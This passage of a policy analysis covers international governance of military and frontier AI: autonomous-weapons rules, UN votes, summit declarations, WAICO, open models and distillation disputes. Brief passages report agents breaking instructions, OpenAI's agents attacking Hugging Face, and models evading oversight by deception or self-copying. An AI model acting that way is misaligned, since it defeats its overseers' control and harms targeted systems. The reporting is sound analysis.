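France, Germany and several other European countries support a two-tier approach. States would outlaw weapons that operate entirely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other autonomous weapons. The rules would cover, for example, where and for how long a weapon may operate and what it may attack. A munition that its commander had limited to a battlefield with no civilians for one hour would fall in the regulated tier, but it would be illegal if nobody could predict or limit what it did.

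The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, wants a stricter version of the same idea. It would ban all unpredictable autonomous weapons and all those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. These rules could allow a munition that seeks out tanks but would ban one that seeks out soldiers. Britain promises human involvement suited to the situation but has argued that existing law is sufficient, so its position is closer to that of the United States than to those of France or Germany.

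China's proposal therefore sounds stricter than American policy but would stop fewer weapons. The European limit depends on whether people can control a weapon's effects, so it could forbid the jammed munition. China's list would not forbid it, and the American directive would leave the decision to the reviewers.

### Summits and votes

A series of summits on responsible military AI has produced non-binding texts that states can endorse.

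| Text | United States | China | Britain, France and Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| American political declaration, 2023 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| Declaration at A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Endorsed |

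China endorsed the Hague text, which was the most general. In Seoul, about 60 governments accepted a more detailed blueprint that included human control and involvement in the use of nuclear weapons. China declined to endorse it, but two months later it affirmed with Biden that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. China may have objected to other parts of the blueprint or preferred to make this promise directly to Washington. By 2026 the Trump administration had also stopped endorsing these texts, and only 35 of the 85 countries at the Spanish summit signed its text.

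The United Nations General Assembly votes on the same subjects every autumn, first in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament.

| First Committee resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| Autonomous weapons, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| Autonomous weapons, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Military AI in general, November 2025 | 166 | 5 | 5 |
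| AI in nuclear command, November 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 |

The 2023 totals come from the United Nations press record, which lists Russia, India, Belarus, Mali and Niger as voting against and China, Israel, Iran and North Korea as abstaining. The United States and the European countries voted in favour. The source for 2024 is *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, published by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. The coalition is also the source for the 2025 totals for autonomous weapons.

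Vote totals differ between the committee and the full General Assembly, which votes a few weeks later, because some countries miss one of the two votes. The Assembly adopted the resolution on autonomous weapons with 152 votes in favour in 2023 and 166 in 2024, according to the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. Comparing a committee total for one year with an Assembly total for another could suggest a trend that isn't there.

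Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States and Russia opposed both of the 2025 resolutions on AI. The American vote against the one on nuclear command is striking because human control had long been American policy. The administration probably opposed it to keep the General Assembly from discussing how American nuclear command works, not because it wants a machine to launch missiles. Many other governments were also wary of that resolution, with 44 abstaining on it and only five on the more general one.

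China's abstention in 2023 kept it out of the small Russian-led group that voted against, but did not commit it to support a treaty.

### The review conference of November 2026

In the week when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the members of the CCW held their seventh review conference in Geneva. UN Secretary-General Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. The members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The members did not agree to begin formal negotiations on a treaty.

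Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. After more than ten years of discussion, the experts at least have a task and a deadline. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in the First Committee a month earlier.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a report by the Afghan agency Khaama Press based on Reuters. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has 128 members and decides by consensus, as it will in 2028, so a single objection can defeat such a proposal. Supporters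 of a treaty could then take it to a forum that decides by majority, but the countries with the most advanced weapons could stay out.

Khaama Press does not list China among the main opponents of a binding mandate. Because the United States and Russia were blocking one, China did not need to reveal how strict a treaty it would accept.

### Why both governments avoid tighter rules

Speed is the most practical reason. A missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers 30 kilometres in about half a minute. A ship's crew may have no time to decide on each incoming missile, so navies already let some defences fire automatically. In attacks, the problem is jamming, which can cut a drone's radio link. Both armies in Ukraine use drones with software that keeps following a target after the link fails. If a person had to approve the final strike, the enemy could defeat the drone by jamming it.

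Kitsch Liao told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide and act before their opponents. American planners have the same aim, and each side can cite the other to justify its own efforts. At the Spanish summit, the Dutch defence minister called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party would be better off if all showed restraint but fears being the only one to do so.

In a war over Taiwan, the United States would fight thousands of kilometres from home against a larger number of nearby Chinese ships and missiles. In 2023 the Pentagon began a programme called Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, partly to offset China's numerical advantage. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, has spoken of filling the Taiwan Strait with drones to delay an invasion. A rule that required a person to approve every strike would weaken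 this plan.

Beijing has its own reason to keep Taiwan out of any military rules it agrees with Washington. It regards the island as part of China and would not want those rules to limit how it could fight there. Global Times (2026) reports that Xi warned Trump about Taiwan in the same Shenzhen conversation. Chinese officials have also long been wary of safety rules for encounters between the two militaries. They compare such rules to giving a speeding driver a seat belt, because the rules could make American patrols near China less risky and therefore more frequent.

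Neither government could easily check whether the other complied. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a software update could let a drone that needed a pilot act alone. Nuclear command is even harder to verify. To prove that a person makes the decision, a government would have to show how its orders travel, which an enemy would need to know to disrupt them.

The US government also resists limits from its own suppliers. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and it labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The government is unlikely to accept broader limits from China if it would not accept these from an American company.

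### The risk of war by accident

For these reasons, each government wants freedom for its own forces. But the other side's forces would have that freedom too, which could be dangerous in a crisis.

Suppose an uncrewed Chinese boat fires on an American ship near Taiwan. The captain does not know whether a commander ordered the attack, the software misidentified the ship, or the boat lost contact with its operators and followed old instructions. The US government has to decide how to respond before it finds out. If both governments had agreed that no machine may attack a crewed ship without a person's approval, and had built their systems to comply, an accidental attack would be less likely.

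Liao expects AI errors to cost lives repeatedly until a catastrophe forces governments to reconsider. He admits that analysts lack concrete scenarios, which is a fair reason for caution about how likely such a war is. Uncrewed systems have also made some incidents easier to contain. In December 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines and returned it five days later. The dispute might have lasted much longer if China had captured a crew.

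Bessent's phrase "major military actions" is vague enough that it could make commanders less cautious, if the Americans assume that a human ordered an attack and the Chinese never accepted a rule requiring that. Defenders of vague wording argue that it lets leaders agree in principle before their militaries are ready to agree on details, and that an officer who cannot predict the other side's machines may keep a greater distance from them. But officers will only be cautious in this way if they know that the danger exists.

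The argument for vagueness is weakest on nuclear early warning. A navy may need a machine to fire within seconds, but neither government gains if the other acts on a false alarm. Each is safer if a person on the other side checks the warning, even though neither could confirm that the other does this. The broad formula that the United States, Britain and France already accept would cover these checks without limiting any weapon in the Taiwan Strait.

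A clearer rule would also have a drawback on the battlefield. If both sides had promised that a person approves every attack on a crewed ship, an attack caused by a malfunction would look as if someone had ordered it. The side whose machine malfunctioned would need to explain that quickly, and the other side would need some reason to believe it.

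## The United Nations, summits and smaller groups as venues

Since 2023 governments have discussed frontier AI at the United Nations, at special summits, in groups of allies, and in talks between Washington and Beijing alone. The venue affects which subjects come up and who can object. China officially puts the UN first, while the Trump administration prefers working with allies and talking directly with Beijing. The EU and Britain take part in almost everything except the US-China talks. Regular contact also makes accidents easier to handle, because a navy whose autonomous weapon fires by mistake can explain itself quickly only if the two governments are already talking.

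### The case for each venue

The argument for the UN, which Beijing makes, is that every country exposed to the risks of AI should have a say in its rules. Countries with advanced AI industries have written most of the rules so far, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), whereas every government has an equal seat at the UN. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, compares governing AI to governing civil aviation. In 1944 governments founded an international body that replaced a patchwork of national rules, and flying became far safer. But every country with an airline needed common rules so that its planes could land abroad, while a country that leads in AI can sell its models almost anywhere without them.

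Summits move faster than the United Nations because the host chooses the guests and the subject. Britain announced its summit in June 2023, and the countries attending agreed to the Bletchley Declaration that November. The host's control is also a weakness, because the next host can choose a different subject.

Allies can share information they would not show a rival, such as a working jailbreak or a good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. A rival government might use the jailbreak, and the test is itself dangerous because its questions and answer key show which steps matter. But a group of allies cannot make rules for companies in countries outside it.

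Talks between the United States and China involve the two governments that matter most. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, and companies from the two countries make almost all the leading general-purpose models. A safety rule that both accepted would cover nearly every model that causes concern, though other countries would have no part in it. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, a commentary from Fudan University said such talks were valuable more for a shared understanding of "bottom lines" and continued dialogue than for quick breakthroughs.

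### Who endorsed the four summit declarations

Each summit ended with a text that governments could endorse or refuse, so it is fairly easy to see where they parted.

| Declaration | China | United States | Britain | EU | Content on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Misuse, loss of control and possible catastrophic harm, in general terms |
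| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Thresholds for severe risk; help with chemical and biological weapons; evading oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Endorsed | General commitment to safe and trustworthy AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | None on catastrophic harm |

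Bletchley is the only one of the four where all these governments endorsed a passage on frontier risk. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, they recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Agreement was easier because they promised so little. They would act "as appropriate" and could choose policies to suit their national circumstances, and no government had to test a model or keep one off the market.

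#### China's absence from the Seoul statement

Six months later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU were much more specific in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They wrote that a model could pose a severe risk if it gave non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work out the thresholds at which these risks become severe and to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris.

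China sent officials to the meeting but did not join the statement. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* mentions that China took part but gives no reason for its absence from the list of signatories. Disagreement about the dangers probably wasn't the reason, since Chinese scientists, including an adviser to the cabinet, had signed red lines on weapons and self-replication in Beijing two months earlier. The ministers' references to human rights don't explain China's absence either, because China accepted similar language at Bletchley and in Paris.

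The planned form of cooperation is a more likely reason. The ministers wanted national AI safety institutes to share test data and develop common guidelines, and China had no such institute. They also recognised a role for governments in promoting outside evaluations of dangerous models. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting and not to the leaders' session the day before. Beijing may not have wanted to endorse the outcome of the ministers' meeting after being left out of the leaders' session.

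Zhipu went further than the Chinese government. On the first day of the summit, it and 15 other developers promised that in extreme cases they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, according to the UK government. More Chinese firms, including MiniMax, had joined the pledge by February 2025 (MLex, 2025). A company that signs alongside OpenAI and Google gains some credibility with foreign customers, and nobody holds it accountable if it breaks the pledge. For the Chinese government, signing would have meant accepting that other states had a legitimate interest in how it evaluates Chinese models. Zhipu probably would not have signed against Beijing's wishes, which is another sign that the government objected more to the arrangement than to the idea of thresholds.

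#### The American and British refusals in Paris

The Paris declaration did not include the thresholds. France had widened the agenda to subjects such as jobs and energy, and 61 countries and regional blocs signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. Xinhua's *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025) reported that China was among them. The EU's member governments had all approved the text four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

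The United States reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its language on inclusivity and diversity. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Vice President Vance opened his speech by saying he was not there to talk about AI safety. He also warned other governments against partnering with authoritarian states on AI (DW, 2025), almost certainly with China in mind.

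Britain gave nearly the opposite reason to Washington, which thought the statement contained too much global governance. A government spokesperson told the BBC that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address hard questions of national security. Britain had a point, since the Seoul ministers had gone into far more detail on weapons. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with.

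Britain's explanation for not signing in Paris became less convincing a year later, when it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contains even less on governance and security. The United States endorsed that declaration too, so a wish to stay close to Washington may have mattered more in Paris than the British government admitted.

#### Why everyone could endorse New Delhi

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The declaration covers skills, energy use, science and wider access to AI. Its paragraph on security recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", and the participants only "take note" of most of the initiatives it mentions. The declaration contains nothing on weapons or loss of control.

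The Trump administration could accept the New Delhi Declaration because it promised respect for national sovereignty and created no regulator, and China could accept it because much of it concerned help for developing countries. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as big on investment and thinner on binding commitments. The leading companies also made pledges, but these concerned data on how people use AI (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, 2026), not the risk thresholds that developers had promised in Seoul.

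### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies by a resolution adopted without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks, without telling governments which policies to adopt. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting at which governments discuss AI with companies, scholars and civil society. Both cover only civilian AI, so military use stays with the disarmament talks.

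The panel has 40 members, selected from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so they don't speak for their governments or employers. Two members are American and two are Chinese. The chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The Trump administration let the resolution pass but opposed what followed. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that Kratsios's speech to the Security Council in September 2025 came the day before the UN launched the Dialogue. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, while China and many American allies voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The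 concern has some basis, because a finding from an official UN body can be used to argue for regulation even if the scientists recommend nothing. But the panel has no power to regulate anyone, and the US vote did not stop American scientists from serving on it.

#### The panel's first report

The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. It covers seven broad areas, from health and education to security, and frontier risk is only one of its subjects. The scientists found no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI, and no guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions. They also reported growing evidence of agents already breaking instructions, ten days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

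Bengio warned that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel also said that governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. This supports taking precautions, though it doesn't show which ones are worth taking.

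The panel found that most countries, including some rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. This may be its most important finding for the UN itself, because an equal seat is less useful to a government that cannot judge what the others tell it. The panel could help by giving every government the same evidence. It plans a fuller report in 2027.

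#### The Dialogue in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired it, had hoped for "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference that founded the UN, but nothing on that scale happened. The Dialogue cannot make binding rules, and much of the discussion concerned the technological gap between the two AI superpowers and everyone else, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026).

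The consultations beforehand, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, explain why. Most groups of contributors, including companies, academics and civil society, ranked safety first. Only governments put capacity building first. That is reasonable for a government without a single large data centre, which already feels the lack of AI and may see a rogue model as a distant problem. But a forum where every government has an equal voice will therefore tend to spend its time on access, even when the scientists advising it are worried about keeping AI under control.

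Finlay, who helped lead the session on safe AI, proposed linking the panel with the national institutes that test models. If governments agreed, Chinese scientists on the panel could discuss testing methods with institutes that China cannot join.

### WAICO

On 16 July 2026, nine days after the Dialogue ended, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Its stated aims are to promote international cooperation and to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). It will be an independent organisation of governments with headquarters in Shanghai.

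Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, an article on a car and technology website, lists all the founders, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya and Kazakhstan. The list does not include India or any member of the EU or the G7, the group of seven large Western-aligned economies. Only four of the 29 founders (China, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya) took part at Bletchley, and twelve are missing from the much longer New Delhi list. China can therefore say that WAICO brings in countries that the summits had left out, but almost none of the governments that have worked on frontier risk belong to it.

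#### The tension with Beijing's support for the UN

China calls the UN the main channel for AI governance, but Caixin Global (2026) notes that WAICO is outside the UN system. If China wanted the UN to lead, it could have put its money and staff into a UN agency. China will have far more influence in an organisation it proposed and hosts than it has in the General Assembly.

China replies that WAICO supports the UN's work. The founding agreement commits WAICO to upholding the purposes of the UN Charter. Xi described the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South, meaning the world's developing countries. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

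The reply is partly convincing. Many international organisations have their own treaties and still work closely with the UN. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, is legally separate but reports to the General Assembly and the Security Council. WAICO could largely remove the tension by accepting a similar duty to report and using the UN panel's findings to guide its safety work. But if it wrote its own technical standards and promoted them among its members, it would compete with the UN regardless of its charter. Little is known yet about how it will make decisions or who will fund it. Guterres's approval is weak evidence on whether WAICO will compete with the UN, because a secretary-general has good reasons to welcome any large initiative from a permanent member of the Security Council.

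On 2 September, ministers from the Group of 20, which includes the United States, China, the EU and Britain, agreed a statement on emerging technologies. The Washington Examiner opinion article *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents the statement as the beginning of an American answer to WAICO, although China agreed to it too. The statement lists topics such as pro-innovation policy and workforce development, which have little to do with frontier risk. Later that month Trump and Xi announced their own dialogue, without waiting for a larger body to take the lead.

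### Groups that leave China out

The most technical of the Western groups began in Seoul, where the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to coordinate work on the science of AI safety (UK government, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, 2024). The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Their safety institutes formed a network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

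Members have run the same tests on the same model and compared the results. In an early exercise on a Meta model, they found that small differences in method could change the scores. A later exercise covered AI agents. Any agreement on thresholds depends on this slow work, because a limit on biological ability means little if Tokyo and London get different scores from the same model.

China is not a member. Its closest counterpart to the members' institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is not a government laboratory, so it would be an awkward fit. Members would also hesitate to share their most sensitive tests with Beijing. Yet many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and the British and American institutes have tested several of them without needing permission. Chinese developers receive the results as criticism from abroad. If Chinese testers had helped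 design the methods, officials in Beijing would find the results harder to dismiss.

In October 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct asking developers to check whether their models could hack, replicate themselves or help with weapons. China had no part in writing it.

By the G7 summit at Evian, France, in June 2026, the discussion had shifted towards access to AI models. The leaders met the heads of AI companies in their final session, only the second formal session to include business figures, according to *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026). The idea of a US-led coalition on AI also came up there. The Next Web (2026) describes a "trusted partner" framework for access to American models and points out that nobody consulted developing countries about it. Chinese officials responded by offering cooperation through the BRICS group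 and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and repeated their support for the UN.

A coalition could be useful for safety because developers could require partners to protect a powerful model against theft and report misuse, and could withdraw access from those who didn't. But just before the meeting, Scott (2026) reported in *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift* that allies were already uneasy about depending on American technology. A country that fears losing access to a model may prefer a weaker one that it can download from China and keep.

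Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, is a group of countries that cooperate to secure the minerals, chips, energy and factories that AI needs, and to depend less on rivals for them. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Israel, Singapore and Australia joined at the start, and India followed in February 2026. The group has no programme for testing models and no safety thresholds. It affects frontier risk only indirectly, by helping its members stay ahead in AI, and from Beijing it looks like the kind of exclusive bloc that Xi's 2023 initiative opposed.

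### Results on frontier risk, and what each choice costs

The Seoul summit produced the most specific government text on frontier risk, but China did not sign on to it. The ministers' plan for thresholds lapsed when the summit series changed its subject. The institutes' network has done the most practical work on measurement, also without China. The UN panel, which has Chinese and American members, has produced clear scientific findings, but no government has to act on them. Washington and Beijing have agreed on a channel for incidents, which no larger forum has done. WAICO, New Delhi and Pax Silica have so far produced nothing specific on frontier risk.

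The United States gives up influence by opposing the UN bodies. Governments that cannot test models themselves will probably rely on the panel, and Washington has made it harder for its diplomats to shape the questions the panel takes up. US opposition also lets China pose as the defender of the UN while giving up very little. In return, Washington avoids rules it believes would slow American companies, but the UN is not close to making any such rules.

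China's choice has different drawbacks. Many governments in the UN and WAICO want access to AI, which suits Chinese diplomacy. But neither venue is much use to a Chinese official worried about a model escaping from a test, because no other founder of WAICO has a leading frontier developer, and the officials and engineers with relevant experience are mostly in the institutes' network. China tells developing countries that a handful of states should not decide, and it also weakens that principle by negotiating alone with Washington.

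Britain and the EU have less influence because they lack leading developers. Britain started the summit series but had lost control of its agenda by the third meeting. The EU has endorsed all four declarations, but if an American model damaged Chinese computers, it would have no place in the official channel between Washington and Beijing, even if the same model was running in Europe.

Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027. Delegates could return to the thresholds that ministers left unfinished in Seoul, and the UN panel's full report should give them newer evidence. To do better than Seoul, the Swiss would have to involve China from the first draft and win over an American administration that has since rejected global rules.

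## Capacity building, sovereignty, open models and chips

At the next talks on frontier risk, many governments will be more worried about being left out of AI than about the risk itself. The Chinese government and many developing countries see exclusion from the technology as a danger in itself, while most Western safety officials put catastrophic risk first. This difference shapes the arguments over aid, inspections, open models and chips.

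### Which danger comes first

The best argument for putting exclusion from AI first is that it already does harm. A rural clinic without a specialist could use a model to read X-rays this year, and each year of delay harms patients. Countries without AI are also easier targets for criminals, who may find flaws in banks' software before the banks do. In July 2026 the chair of the Shanghai conference called for urgent action on the uneven distribution of resources and the "unfair distribution of power", according to Jiemian. Johanna Costigan argued in the DigiChina forum that China's offer to protect developing countries from exclusion probably carries more weight in countries without frontier laboratories, which make up most of the world.

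Safety officials can reply that a country can catch up after a late start, but nobody can undo an engineered pandemic. Poor countries would probably suffer most from one. Rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccine doses, and many African countries waited months for theirs. Kenya's government therefore has as much reason as Britain's to want dangerous models held back.

Beijing replies that the leading countries could use the delay to make their lead permanent. Training officials, or giving farmers a model that recognises crop diseases, adds almost nothing to the risk of catastrophe, while publishing a model that can plan cyberattacks adds a good deal. Developing countries could get most of what they ask for without any loss of safety, so the two priorities conflict only over the strongest models and the chips that train them.

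### Two resolutions at the United Nations

In 2024 the United States and China each led a General Assembly resolution on AI, and each supported the other's.

| | US-led resolution | China-led resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 21 March 2024, without a vote | 1 July 2024, without a vote |
| Sponsors | More than 120 | More than 140 |
| Main subject | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI for development | Help for developing countries to build and use AI |
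| Emphasis | Human rights and national rules | Equal access and fair business conditions |
| Frontier risk | General wording on risks | General wording on risks |

China was not among the first sponsors listed on the American draft resolution, the United Nations' *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, but it joined them later. UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* reports that the Assembly stressed human rights at every stage from the design of AI systems to their use. The final resolution also encouraged governments to develop regulation, according to IISD's *UNGA steers use of safe, secure, trustworthy AI for sustainable development* (2024).

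The Chinese text aims mainly to increase the technological capabilities of developing countries, according to JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024). In the text, the Assembly also called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Chinese diplomats could cite that phrase against export controls, even if American diplomats accepted it as harmless and routine.

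That difference showed on the day the resolution was adopted. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, said he appreciated the positive American role in the process but strongly criticised a proposed US Treasury rule to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*. The two governments agreed on the goal of closing the gap between rich and poor countries, but not on whether American restrictions on China widen it.

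### Aid from China and the West

In September 2024 China promised developing countries ten training courses and seminars by the end of 2025. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 added joint laboratories, shared data and help with computing infrastructure. A year later the state planning agency published an AI Development Cooperation Action Plan, which, as DigiChina notes, mentions providing "global public scientific goods" to the Global South. China also offers membership of WAICO and use of its open models.

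Western governments made similar offers under previous leaders. In 2023 Britain, Canada and other donors launched an £80 million AI programme that started in Africa. In September 2024 the Biden administration and eight American technology companies promised more than $100 million for AI in developing countries. But the Trump administration closed the US aid agency in July 2025, and Britain is cutting its aid budget to 0.3% of national income. Washington's main offer is now to help American companies sell complete packages of chips, models and applications abroad, with support from government lenders.

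There is little evidence on how much of this help has arrived. Officials from nearly 40 countries attended China's first workshop in Shanghai in 2024, but attendance does not show whether anyone could build or run an AI system afterwards. The chair's statement of July 2026 contains no figures on how much help was delivered.

The clearest result so far comes from companies. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Even with a free model, a country still needs someone to pay for computers and adapt the model to local languages.

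Both kinds of help can create dependence. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China says the popularity of open Chinese models gives Beijing a rare chance to build global reliance on its technology. American packages can also make countries reliant on American technology. The choice between the two can be narrow. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would run AI servers on Huawei chips, and her office withdrew the remarks the next day. Washington had just warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's most advanced chips could break American law. China's commerce ministry replied that the US was depriving other countries of the right to develop AI, according to SHINE's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*.

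### Sovereignty and outside inspection

Chinese officials tell developing countries that each may govern AI in its own way. The Cyberspace Administration's 2026 initiative on agents has a section on "respecting diverse governance models", and respect for sovereignty is one of WAICO's founding principles. A country receiving help therefore need not copy Western rules on privacy or speech. Applied to frontier risk, the same principle means Chinese regulators decide whether a Chinese model is safe, and foreign inspectors have no right to check.

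China's proposal for countries to recognise each other's testing platforms fits this view, since a foreign government would accept a Chinese laboratory's result instead of repeating the test. This works for electrical goods, where laboratories share methods and allow audits, but it would be of little use for AI models until both sides agreed on what to test.

China has a good reason to distrust inspectors. Anyone who examines a model's code and training methods could also steal them, and American officials acknowledged in 1999 that their spies had worked under cover of UN weapons inspections in Iraq. But China accepts inspections of declared chemical factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose rules also bind the other members. It objects most to inspectors who would answer to a rival.

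Beijing's respect for diversity may also have limits. Taiwan is building its own language model to depend less on Chinese data and models, and Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that effort.

The United States resists outside control just as firmly, as Trump told the APEC leaders in November. He has also pressed other countries to change their rules, threatening tariffs in August 2025 on those whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American companies. Leading American developers have voluntarily let Britain's AI Security Institute test their models before release, but Beijing could not expect the same access.

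Open release lets foreign testers examine a model without anyone's permission. British and American testers did this with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but Chinese testers could not do the same with Claude Mythos. Foreign governments can therefore inspect China's best models more easily than America's, though they can learn little from the weights about how a company trained a model or what it has not released.

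### Why both governments encourage open models

Chinese developers were behind the American leaders and had less computing power. According to ChinaTalk, they gave up revenue by publishing their weights but gained users and trust abroad. Publishing weights also supports Beijing's argument about equality. A university in Kenya that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides later.

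Schaefer notes two pressures against open models. Rising training costs make paid, closed models more tempting, and releasing weights becomes more dangerous as models improve. In Shanghai, Xi nevertheless repeated his support for open source. The chair's statement was more qualified, calling for open-source development "in a responsible manner" and respect for companies' own choices.

Open release makes it harder to agree on rules against misuse. If both governments required developers to cut off any user who tried to build a weapon, OpenAI could comply, but Moonshot could not cut off people running downloaded copies of its models. The rule would therefore burden Chinese companies much more, and a Chinese negotiator might suspect that this was its purpose.

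MacCarthy and Schonander expect this reaction if Washington uses safety talks to press China on open models. They suggest joint technical work on making such models more secure, which they call an unsolved problem. This would avoid a quarrel, but downloaded copies would stay in circulation while the research continues.

American policy would also make such pressure look inconsistent. A Biden administration report in July 2024 recommended against restricting open models for now, and the Trump administration's 2025 Action Plan describes them as having "geostrategic value". Developers around the world tend to build on free models, so if the only good ones are Chinese, much of the world's software will depend on Chinese technology.

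### The charge of distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer collects a strong model's answers to a large number of questions, along with its reasoning where possible, and trains a new model to respond in the same way. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic and other American developers forbid customers from distilling their models into competing ones.

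In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, though it attributed only about 150,000 of these to DeepSeek. The dispute grew in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 and White House officials said the company had stolen the capabilities of Anthropic's most powerful model. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, also suggested that Moonshot had evaded American chip controls, and Bessent threatened sanctions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026).

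Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, on 9 June, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July, so any distillation from Fable could have affected only the last stages of Kimi K3's training. The charge is plausible because a developer gains most from another model's worked answers in those stages, but distillation would not explain all of Kimi K3's success.

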